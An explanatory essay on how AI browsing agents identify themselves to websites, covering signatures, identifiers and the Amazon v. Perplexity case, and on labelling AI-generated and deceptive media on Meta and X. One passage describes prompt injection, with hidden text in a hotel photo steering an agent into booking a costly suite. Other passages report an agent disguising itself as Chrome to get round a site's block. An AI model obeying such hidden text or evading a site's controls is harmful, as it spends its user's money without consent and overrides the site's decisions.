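The simplest signal is a name, which an agent's maker can put in the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser sends to describe the software making the request. A site can then list that name in its robots.txt file, a public notice of which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports a test in which ChatGPT-User, one of OpenAI's declared visitors, read the file and stopped when it forbade access. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

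A robots.txt file cannot refer to software that declares no name of its own. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) describes this problem with an assistant that Meta launched in September.

A declared name is also weak evidence, because nothing stops a program from using another program's name. The reason isn't always sinister. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technology blog post, explains that websites often read a browser's user-agent string and withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers added one another's names. Chrome's string mentions Mozilla and Safari's engine, and Vivaldi and Brave often present themselves as Chrome.

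If the company behind an agent publishes its network addresses, a site can also check whether a request comes from one of them. This works for agents that run on the company's own servers, but not for an agent built into a browser on someone's laptop, because its requests come from the same connection as the owner's.

A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposed open standard, applies it to automated visitors, and Cloudflare reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The process has five steps:

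1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard place on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software assembles a short text, m, which includes the name of the site it is visiting, the time, an expiry time and a reference to the key.
3. The software computes a signature, s = Sign(private key, m), and sends it with the request, usually along with a pointer to the company's published keys.
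4. The site fetches the public key and computes Verify(public key, m, s). The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced s and nobody has changed m.
5. The site decides whether to admit the visitor, limit what it can do or turn it away.

A thief who copied a signature couldn't use it on another site, because the signed text includes the site's name. The signature would also soon expire.

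### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the company's private key, and that nobody has altered the signed parts. If the site's operator trusts the company to guard its key, the signature is a much more reliable way to identify the visiting agent's company than a name, which anyone can type.

However, the signature doesn't identify the user or show that the user wanted this particular order. It also doesn't show that the company is honest, since a fraudster can create a key and publish it on their own website. The parts of the request that the company didn't sign could have changed on the way.

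A signature does not protect against an agent that goes wrong. Educated Guesswork describes prompt injection, in which an AI model treats text hidden in a web page or image as an instruction. For example, a hotel owner could hide text in a photograph requesting the most expensive suite. An agent that obeyed would send a validly signed booking for a room its user never asked for.

Agents that run in a user's own browser are harder to fit into this scheme. If every copy of the browser contained the company's private key, someone could extract it and sign anything. The company could sign each request on its own servers instead, but it would then learn which sites its users visit, if it didn't know already.

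Websites also can't conclude much from a missing signature. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits, 100 of them from agents, and 40 of those agents sign. If the shop blocks signed agents, it turns away the 40 that identified themselves, and 60 agents remain among the other 960 visits. Blocking is the harshest form of the disclosure penalty, since the agent loses the whole transaction and not just some of the other side's trust. Shops that want agents to sign have to offer something in return, such as faster access or fewer security checks.

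### Tying an agent to someone responsible

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and several colleagues propose unique identifiers that could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the agent). An "agent card" attached to the identifier would hold further details. When an agent makes a payment, the identifier might be visible only to the bank, or to both the bank and the shop.

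*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. It compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about all 747s. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where a system can have a large effect on the world, for instance by making financial transactions or contacting real people.

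A third paper from the group, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), explains why existing logins aren't enough. Many websites let an app act on a user's account through an OAuth token, a digital pass with limited permissions. But the token can't link an agent's activity across sites, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. With an identifier that does both, investigators could trace an incident to its source and stop only the agent causing harm.

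Uniqueness is important here. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an identifier formally as an attribute i that every agent in a domain has and that takes different values for different agents:

value(i, x₁) ≠ value(i, x₂) whenever x₁ ≠ x₂

An attribute that isn't unique to one agent is only a partial identifier, which narrows down the possibilities. "Runs on Claude" is an example, since thousands of agents could share it. The paper favours identifiers that agents' software generates cryptographically, which avoids dependence on a single registrar. But a unique number that isn't linked to anyone's name gives an injured party no one to sue.

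*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) deals with permission. It builds on the systems that let people log in to one site with an account from another, in which an identity provider vouches for the user. The provider could also vouch that an agent exists and map its internet-wide identifier to a local one. A shop could check an agent's order against a signed record of what the user has allowed, such as "may spend up to $50 on groceries until Friday".

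| Signal | Whom the agent acts for | What it may do | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI" | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Self-declared name | Perhaps the company, unverified | Not shown | Not shown |
| Valid signature | The company behind the key, but not the user | Not shown | A company to contact, which may deny liability |
| Identifier linked to user, developer and deployer | The user, if the shop may see that part | Only if the agent card includes it | Named parties, though a court decides between them |
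| Signed record of the user's permission | The user | The limits the user set | Evidence of whether the agent exceeded its limits |

### The objections

Identifiers help investigators by linking an agent's activities, but those links also threaten its owner's privacy. If an agent uses the same identifier at every shop, clinic and news site its owner sends it to, anyone who can combine those records can piece together much of the owner's life. A fresh identifier for every session would prevent this, but investigators could then no longer connect incidents unless somebody kept a list linking the identifiers. Limiting who can see which information, as Chan and colleagues suggest for payments, is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on whoever keeps the list being trustworthy.

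*Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. Systems that rely on certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, would inherit those companies' security weaknesses.

The burden is also uneven. A large AI company can easily manage keys and answer complaints, but a student who writes a small agent may struggle to get any site to recognise it. Websites would have to check the identifiers too. Chan and colleagues point out that a service used only by agents could demand an identifier, but that this would be harder for a service with other visitors. A shop can't turn away everyone without an identifier, because most of them may be people. Requiring identifiers for all software might not be feasible either, since ordinary programs have never had them.

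The most contested objection is that identification lets a dominant website shut out competitors, an issue at the centre of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store that August and asked Perplexity to identify it, as Amazon's conditions of use require. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block, and presented Comet as Google Chrome.

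Amazon argued that it needs to recognise agents to manage security risks, and that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. It also complained that the agent bypassed the personalised shopping experience and might not choose the best price or delivery option. It sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Perplexity believes an agent has the same permissions as the user who sends it. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of blocking customers' choice of assistant. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from sponsored products that an outside agent could ignore.

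According to SCC Online (2026), Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant should have identified itself partly because a user-agent string would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity could therefore expect to lose access if the assistant identified itself honestly.

Identification would have told Amazon less than the dispute suggests. Comet's agent works inside the customer's own logged-in account, so Amazon already knew whose account it was and whose card would be charged. If the agent had identified itself, Amazon would also have known that software was clicking the buttons, but not whether the customer had approved the purchase or whether a malicious page had hijacked the agent.

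Perplexity's earlier shopping service was a better example of missing information. According to Kaba's letter, in November 2024 the service placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, and customers could have trouble returning goods. Under that arrangement, Amazon couldn't see whom a purchase was for.

### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Jones Day (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken anti-hacking laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling against a company that kept entering Facebook's computers after a similar demand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court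 for the western United States, suspended the injunction before it took effect.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the anti-hacking laws. The assistant couldn't have gained access itself because, in the opinion's words, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

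The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They found the claims about worse prices or products abstract, and the security concerns unconvincing.

Educated Guesswork is sceptical of drawing the line at whose computer sends the request. Amazon's lawyer had argued that the user can't be acting alone because the agent stops working when its connection to Perplexity is cut. The post answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's machine, and the agent would then work without that connection, but Amazon would still be unhappy. It also points out that a company could send its own commands through a customer's browser, so the traffic would come from the customer's computer without the customer directing it. The computer's location is therefore a poor guide to who is responsible.

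The ruling is narrow. It came at a preliminary stage, and the judges left room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or its maker's servers communicate directly with the website. They did not decide that agents may hide what they are, and they left contract and other claims open. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit let its decision stand on 10 September.

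### After the ruling

Amazon turned to its terms of service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Evidence that those servers dealt with Amazon directly would matter a great deal, because the August decision assumed they didn't.

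Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. It objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use passwords in secure storage without seeing them. A self-declared name or a signature can't settle the disagreement about passwords, because neither shows how an agent handles them.

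Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for an agent that places orders through its own account, but weaker for one that runs in the customer's browser, which is closer to a tool the customer has picked. Educated Guesswork objects that a website could use the same argument to ban ad blockers in its terms and then sue a browser maker whose software didn't disclose that it had one. A law could require agents to identify themselves while limiting the reasons a dominant shop may refuse them. Without such limits, the shop's rivals have a good reason to keep their agents anonymous.

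The move to contract law also changes who faces legal risk. An August footnote confirms that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms for users, and the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what that means for Perplexity's customers. The popup that Muse's users saw refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A shopper could therefore break those conditions because of how an agent presents itself to Amazon, even if the shopper cannot see or change this.

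## Labels that warn of deception

A harm label addresses whether an item misleads more directly than a process label does, and in experiments the two lowered belief in misleading images by about the same amount. But someone has to decide which items deserve the warning. That requires a claim to check, someone to check it, a standard for how misleading an item must be to get the label, and a way to appeal.

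### Which claim is false

Whether a picture is false often depends on what people take it to show. In June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, Israel's foreign minister shared a video that appeared to show an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The prison really had been attacked, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated. A fact-checker would find the post true if checking whether the prison was attacked, but probably false if checking whether the video showed the attack.

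The claim usually comes from the caption, so a harm label belongs on the post rather than the file. The same fake clip might mislead on a page that calls itself a news source and do no harm in an article that exposes it. But some clips contain the claim themselves, so the label can apply to every copy. Kroet, in *Meta’s AI labelling ‘inconsistent’, internal oversight board finds*, reports on a probably manipulated recording of two Iraqi Kurdish politicians discussing how to rig an election. The Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts, called Meta's failure to label every copy "incoherent and unjustifiable".

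### Meta's three labels

Meta uses one process label and two that warn of deception. As of the Board's ruling in March 2026, they worked as follows.

| Label | When it applies | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| AI info | The file has a standard AI signal, or the person posting declares AI use | Meta's software, automatically |
| High Risk | The post is especially likely to seriously mislead people about an important public matter, and there are reliable signs that someone created or altered it digitally | Only Meta's in-house policy teams, after human review |
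| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that AI was used | Only Meta's in-house policy teams, after human review |

The High Risk label is close to a harm label, but it applies only to digitally created or altered content. A real photograph of a crowd with a false caption can't get it, even if it misleads many people. The High Risk AI label combines a harm label with a provenance label.

Neither label makes Meta show a post to fewer people, though people who try to reshare it may see a pop-up. Meta hasn't explained the system to its users in much detail, and the Board says its own decisions contain the only detailed public description of the three labels.

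Meta's manipulated-media rules used to apply only to AI-generated material. CyberScoop's *Meta’s Oversight Board slams company policies for manipulated media* reports that the Board criticised this limit in a February 2024 ruling on a video of President Biden that someone had edited misleadingly without AI. A later case shows the benefit of covering edits made with or without AI. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes real footage of a protest in Serbia to which someone had added chants of "Duterte", the name of a former Philippine president. About 100,000 users saw it. In the Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Board agreed that the video could stay up but found that it needed the High Risk label.

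Outside the United States, Meta also pays independent fact-checkers, who can rate a post "false" or "altered". Meta can then label the post and show it to fewer people. Fact-checkers can therefore flag the miscaptioned crowd photograph, if they get to it.

### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war, a Facebook page posted a 23-second video of wrecked buildings amid smoke and rubble. Text over it read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down", presumably a reference to the Israeli city. The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers, and the person posting was in the Philippines. The video got more than 700,000 views.

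There were plenty of signs that it was fake. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene, and several commenters pointed out that AI had made it. The news agency AFP had identified a very similar TikTok video as false and AI-generated.

Meta's processes still failed at every stage, according to the Oversight Board's full decision. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but the automated systems didn't prioritise it for human review. On the day it appeared, a misinformation classifier sent it to the fact-checkers' queue, which held more posts than they could review, and nobody rated it. Meta could detect AI signals automatically only in still images, so the post would get an "AI info" label only if the page's owners disclosed that their supposedly live footage was AI-generated. Only the policy teams could apply a High Risk label, and no one had referred the post to them.

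One of the six users appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on Facebook. The complaint did not clearly show that the user knew the video was AI-generated. When the Board took the case in November, Meta's policy teams examined the post for the first time and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. Meta explained in its *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) that it removes misinformation if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and that this video did neither.

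After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for misrepresenting identity, links to a disabled account and artificially inflating engagement. This removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a programme that lets viewers pay creators.

On 10 March 2026, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post without a High Risk AI label. It agreed that the post didn't meet the threshold for removal, but found it could mislead the public on an important matter at a critical time. By then nearly nine months had passed and the video was gone, so none of its viewers saw the label. The Board's researchers had also found several other versions on Meta's platforms weeks after the original, none of them labelled.

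### Seven recommendations and Meta's reply

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. It doesn't have to adopt the Board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them within 60 days. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* makes seven recommendations, and Meta responded on 8 May 2026.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Stop depending on outside partners to flag misinformation that risks imminent harm in a crisis | Says its existing processes already cover this |
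| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Explain the penalties for not declaring AI content | Assessing whether this is feasible |
| Show Content Credentials to users wherever they exist | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI audio, video and images | Partly implemented |
| Put provenance records and invisible watermarks in everything Meta's AI tools make | Partly implemented |
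| Apply High Risk and High Risk AI labels much more often | Assessing whether this is feasible |

Five of the seven recommendations are mainly about identifying AI content, although the complaint against the Haifa video was that it deceived people. Better detection would help reviewers find such videos, but the Board directly asked for more warnings about deception only in the last recommendation. It also asked Meta to report how many of those warnings it applied in each quarter of 2026.

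The Board's argument for separate AI rules is close to the distinction between how content is made and whether it causes harm. Meta's labelling rules are part of its misinformation policy, and the Board thought this could confuse people because not all AI content is meant to deceive.

In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair, Mansour, called Meta's refusal a missed opportunity. Meta had pointed to its "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", which experts help prepare before critical events, but Mansour objected that these claims work only for crises Meta can predict. Mansour also worried about the two feasibility assessments, because a few earlier ones had stayed open for more than two years. Meta's December 2026 rules at least make one penalty public, which is that Meta stops recommending undeclared realistic AI posts.

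### A joke about a politician

The Haifa video was a fairly easy case because almost nobody would defend it as a joke. On 4 November 2025, a Hungarian page posted an eight-second, apparently AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, in an exaggerated fit of frustration. It got more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision left the video up.

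Meta later told the Oversight Board that the video wouldn't have merited a label even if someone had referred it to the policy teams. The Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) gives two of Meta's reasons: the video appeared well before the April 2026 election, and it "seems intended for comedic effect", which Meta thought made serious deception unlikely. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) repeats the second reason.

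Whether a post was meant as a joke is weak evidence of what viewers believed. More than 1,400 of the post's about 3,000 reactions were laughing, but an opponent of Magyar who thought the outburst was real might have laughed too.

The association of European fact-checkers, EFCSN (2026), argued in a comment to the Board that neither comic intent nor distance from an election should exempt a realistic AI video from labeling. It proposed a lower standard, requiring a label whenever there is a reasonable risk of materially deceiving a significant part of the public. It also disputed the Board's description of the video as a complaint about automated campaign calls. EFCSN's Hungarian member traced the joke to a leak from the app of Magyar's party that exposed personal data on 200,000 activists and supporters, a major news story at the time. Someone judging the video without following Hungarian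 news closely could easily have missed the reference.

The Board announced the case on 23 April, 11 days after Magyar's party won the election. The person who posted the video deleted it after a panel had begun deliberating, so the Board ended its review on 12 May without ruling. Posters can therefore end a case by deleting the post, which by then may have reached nearly everyone it was going to reach.

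### When the judges disagree

A third case shows how much reasonable judges can differ. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to excuse rape by refugees. She never made the remarks. She and another person reported the video, but no human at Meta reviewed it.

Meta, the Board's majority and two groups of dissenters gave four different answers to the question of how to treat it as misinformation:

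- Meta wanted no label. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*, it cited low engagement and the video's "satirical" nature.
- One minority of the Board thought a High Risk label too restrictive and preferred "AI info".
- The majority thought the video called for a High Risk AI label.
- Another minority would have removed it, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

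In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take the video down anyway, as hate speech against refugees, and some members also disagreed with that decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across this case and another it decided the same day.

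These judges had the same video and months to think about it. They agreed that the councillor hadn't said the words, but disagreed about how much harm the video could do and how much a warning restricts the person who posted it. A process label avoids most of that disagreement.

### Slow checks and free speech

Fact-checkers' capacity limits how many posts get rated. In September 2026, EDMO's network published only about 50 articles a day for the whole EU and Norway. Like the Haifa video, the Duterte video was queued for review and nobody rated it, although Philippine fact-checkers had rated similar videos false. Meta copies a rating only to identical and nearly identical posts, and the text added to the Haifa video may have been enough to prevent a match. Looser matching would catch more copies, but it would also label more posts with a different meaning.

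EFCSN concludes that the bar for a label should be lower than for a full fact-check, since software could label content widely at almost no extra cost per item. That argument works for process labels, although EFCSN knows of no technology that can apply even these reliably. A warning about deception still requires somebody to work out what viewers will believe.

The Board also limits what Meta may do about misleading posts by testing restrictions on speech against international human rights law, which requires rules to be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. In the Board's view, preventing people from being misled is not, on its own, a legitimate reason to restrict expression. A High Risk AI label on the Haifa video met this test because it was much less intrusive than removal and because false images could leave civilians in a war without reliable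 information.

Some Board members also wanted Meta to demote such posts or stop recommending them. Experiments give this view some support, since they found that people who doubt a labelled image are often just as willing to share it. But the more a label reduces a post's audience, the more a mistaken label harms the person who posted it.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for both suppressing political speech and failing to act on harmful content around elections. It cited Meta's removal of an Instagram account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States and its restrictions on the ad accounts of Brazil's president. Both cases involved action against accounts rather than labels, but the staff and software that made those errors would presumably also help apply High Risk labels if Meta greatly expanded their use.

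### Notes written by users

A platform can also let its users judge whether a post is misleading. X developed a system for this called Community Notes, which Meta chose in January 2025 to replace its American fact-checkers. Volunteers write short notes adding context to a post, other volunteers rate the notes, and the platform publishes those that people with different viewpoints find helpful. A note can correct a miscaptioned photograph as easily as an AI fake.

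X's published algorithm estimates each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously user u tends to rate, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. X generally shows a note if i_n reaches about 0.4.

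Suppose μ is 0.4, half of the raters are at +1 on the viewpoint scale and half at −1, and none is unusually generous. If everyone on one side finds a note helpful and nobody on the other does, the best fit is i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5, and the note stays hidden. If 90% of each side finds it helpful, i_n is 0.5 and the note appears. The real software also pulls these estimates towards zero. Because the standard is agreement rather than truth, an accurate note on a divisive subject may never appear.

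The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes it examined on X had never reached the public. The average delay before publication had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025, which is still far too long for a video like the Haifa one.

The notes that do appear reduce reposts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts on X that received notes with a statistical estimate of how the same posts would have done without them. Reposts were nearly half lower than the estimate after a note appeared, but only a little more than a tenth lower over the post's whole life. The ratio of these figures suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note arrived.

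Explanations also seem to help. In a 2024 experiment, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs found that Americans across the political spectrum trusted a note giving context more than a flag that only marked content as misleading. A note gives readers the reason for the warning, so they can reject the warning if the reason is poor.

### How the law treats intent

Courts and regulators have long judged deception, and what must be proved varies by area of law. In consumer protection law, the test is mostly the effect on consumers. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their choice. The regulator doesn't have to show that the advertiser meant to mislead. Similarly, an advertisement can break the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices even if every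 fact in it is correct, when its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase.

A hotel that made its pool look twice as large in a brochure would probably break both sets of rules, whether it used AI or a wide-angle lens. A standard based on effect suits advertising because anyone can measure the pool, the hotel is easy to find, and the usual remedy is to correct the brochure.

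Election law more often requires a guilty state of mind, partly because the penalties can be criminal and partly because political speech has stronger protection. A 2019 Texas law made it a crime to create a deepfake video and distribute it within 30 days of an election if the person intended to injure a candidate or influence the result. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, banned people from distributing materially deceptive election content "with malice", which meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The law allowed satire if it carried a label.

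Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video using an AI imitation of her voice, sued over the California law. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the right to free speech, even though it required proof of knowledge or recklessness. Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose serious risks, but he thought the law was far too broad and that people could answer false content with speech of their own. He also rejected the compulsory satire label, which had to be as large as the largest text in the video and would have filled the screen in Kohls's case.

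### Why a label can rarely judge intent

Whoever labels a post has only the post and perhaps a few hours to judge what someone intended, whereas a court can order the person to hand over messages and payment records, hear witnesses and take a year to decide. A label that wrongly accused someone of lying could also be defamatory.

Meta's "comedic effect" reasoning relies on a reviewer guessing the purpose of a video from eight seconds of footage, and anyone who wants to avoid a label learns to add a joke. A standard based on what viewers are likely to believe would exempt recognisable satire and apply equally to deliberate fakes and jokes that viewers mistake for real.

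Evidence about intent is more useful for deciding what to do about an account. In the Haifa case, the best evidence of deception was outside the video. The page posed as a news outlet, and its administrators misrepresented who they were. Meta's rules against fake identities and engagement abuse already covered this, and it could act without deciding whether the buildings were real, but it looked at the evidence only after the Board asked.

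## Labels that give detail, credit or proof of a real recording

A warning about deception requires someone to judge the item, which platforms rarely manage in time. A label that gives readers better facts about where the item came from can be more useful than "AI-generated" without requiring that judgment. It could describe what AI did and who checked the work, name someone responsible for it, or show that a camera recorded the picture.

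### Describing what AI did

A detailed label on the newspaper's flood picture might read "AI illustration, used because we had no photograph; checked by our picture editor". Readers would learn why the newspaper used the picture and that it isn't a record of the flood.

News audiences ask for this kind of detail. In 2024, Trusting News, a project that advises newsrooms, surveyed the audiences of ten news organisations and received more than 6,000 responses, according to The Journalist's Resource. Of those who answered, 94% wanted newsrooms to disclose AI use, 87% wanted to know why they used it, and 92% wanted to know that a human had vetted the result. Several organisations recruited people on their own websites, so the respondents were probably keener readers than most.

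Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested three levels of label detail on 105 people, nearly all undergraduates. The basic label read "AI-generated". The moderate label added a short description of the image and the name of the AI model. The most detailed label also warned that the image might not accurately represent real events. Each participant saw two AI images with each label, plus two unlabelled real photographs.

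On five-point scales, participants rated the most detailed label 0.70 points clearer than the basic one and 1.15 points more informative. But the amount of detail made no significant difference to how believable the images seemed or whether people would like or share them. The subject of the image mattered more, with participants finding scenery, animals and portraits about 0.45 points more believable than protests, police and robot troops.

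Chen and colleagues conclude that platforms can add detail without losing engagement. Their result is also discouraging, because the added warning resembled a harm label but didn't detectably lower belief. Hybrid labels did lower belief in Wittenberg and colleagues' much larger experiments, so Chen and colleagues' study may have been too small to detect the effect. It also had no unlabelled AI images for comparison. None of its labels covered which part of an image AI had made, why, or whether anyone had checked it, although 24% of participants wanted to know whether AI had made all or only part of an image.

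Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested notices that did mention a human check. They analysed answers from 34 people who read short news articles that ChatGPT had produced from mainstream reports. Everyone first read four articles with no notice. In two later sessions, one group saw a one-line notice about AI's role, and the other saw a paragraph that listed what AI had done, said that journalists had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

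| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Articles whose source people chose to check | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice significantly lowered trust in the lifestyle articles. The fall in subscriptions narrowly missed significance overall but was significant when AI had written most of the article. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed notice.

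The study can't show whether the words about human review helped, because they came in the same paragraph as a longer account of AI's work. The session without a notice always came first, so practice or boredom could explain some of the differences. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, mentioning a journalist's role removed the label's effect, but they measured ratings of headlines, not willingness to subscribe.

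Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, compared notices about different AI tasks in an experiment with 683 people. Every kind of notice made news seem less trustworthy on average, though reactions varied, partly depending on readers' politics.

The verb in a label also affects how credible people find a story. In an experiment by Merle, Krueger and Schneider, which Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* summarises, people rated the credibility of the same fashion story 5.03 out of 7 when it was labelled "AI-influenced", 4.41 when it was labelled "AI-assisted" and 3.85 when it was labelled "AI-generated". This gives publishers a reason to choose the vaguest term, "AI-influenced", which could cover almost anything.

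Readers also can't check most of what a detailed label tells them. In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, the articles written mostly by AI carried a notice that human editors had reviewed them. The news outlet was fictional, and the researchers' only editing was to cut the occasional paragraph, but participants couldn't have known that. A list of sources is easier to check. Prajod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which listing the sources behind AI-generated articles reduced the loss of trust.

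Length is another problem. Prajod and colleagues told everyone to read the notice, but excluded six people who had missed it or not read it in at least one session. Fifteen participants suggested a short label that readers could open for more detail, though the detail would help only those who opened it. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) describes prototypes for showing how people and AI divided the work on an article, including timelines and a chatbot.

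### Naming someone who answers for it

Two of Prajod and colleagues' participants said they cared more about which outlet was disclosing something than about what it disclosed. Similarly, in Merle and colleagues' study, the label's wording didn't significantly change how credible people found the publisher, but people rated the news agency Reuters as more credible than a marketing company's blog.

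A publisher can give credit by showing who made an item and how, or accept responsibility by answering for any errors. *Unspectacular Feed*, a November 2026 study by LeeYouk and Karahalios of MIT, tests crediting in a prototype social media feed. Creators choose from a list of AI techniques and can add their purpose, the model, the original image and a summary of the prompt. They can also mark the altered area. Viewers can open this record. Each creator's profile shows how many of their posts involve AI and how many of those they disclosed, which is meant to reward honesty.

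Fifteen creators each played a magazine editor covering the conflict between the United States and Iran, and uploaded three AI-made or AI-edited images. Another 15 people each rated nine posts, a third of which used unaltered photographs. In 26 of the 135 ratings, the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. For an AI image of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.53 out of 5 and trust in the image averaged 1.73. That seems the right reaction, since an honest account of how a scene was fabricated gives viewers no reason to believe it happened.

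The creators' records were less encouraging. All 15 received the same fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike and a description of how it was made. Nine listed the technique as "scene simulation", two as "scene extension", two as "visual enhancement", one as "public-figure simulation" and one as "audio cleanup", although the picture had no sound. Another image came with no original, but nine creators attached a supposed source picture. Nothing suggests that they meant to deceive anyone.

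Crediting also takes work. The median creator spent about 17 minutes on the three posts, and eight of the 15 said detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI.

The prototype has a detector to catch undisclosed AI, but in the researchers' tests it found only 73% of fully generated images and 35% of edited ones. If the creator doesn't declare any AI use and the detector finds none, the post shows "No AI involvement detected". About two thirds of undeclared AI edits would therefore get this falsely reassuring notice.

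Fourteen of the 15 viewers said profile information influenced their trust in posts, which gives deceivers a reason to build a good record. The researchers warn that someone could admit to removing a small object from a picture while hiding that AI had generated the whole image.

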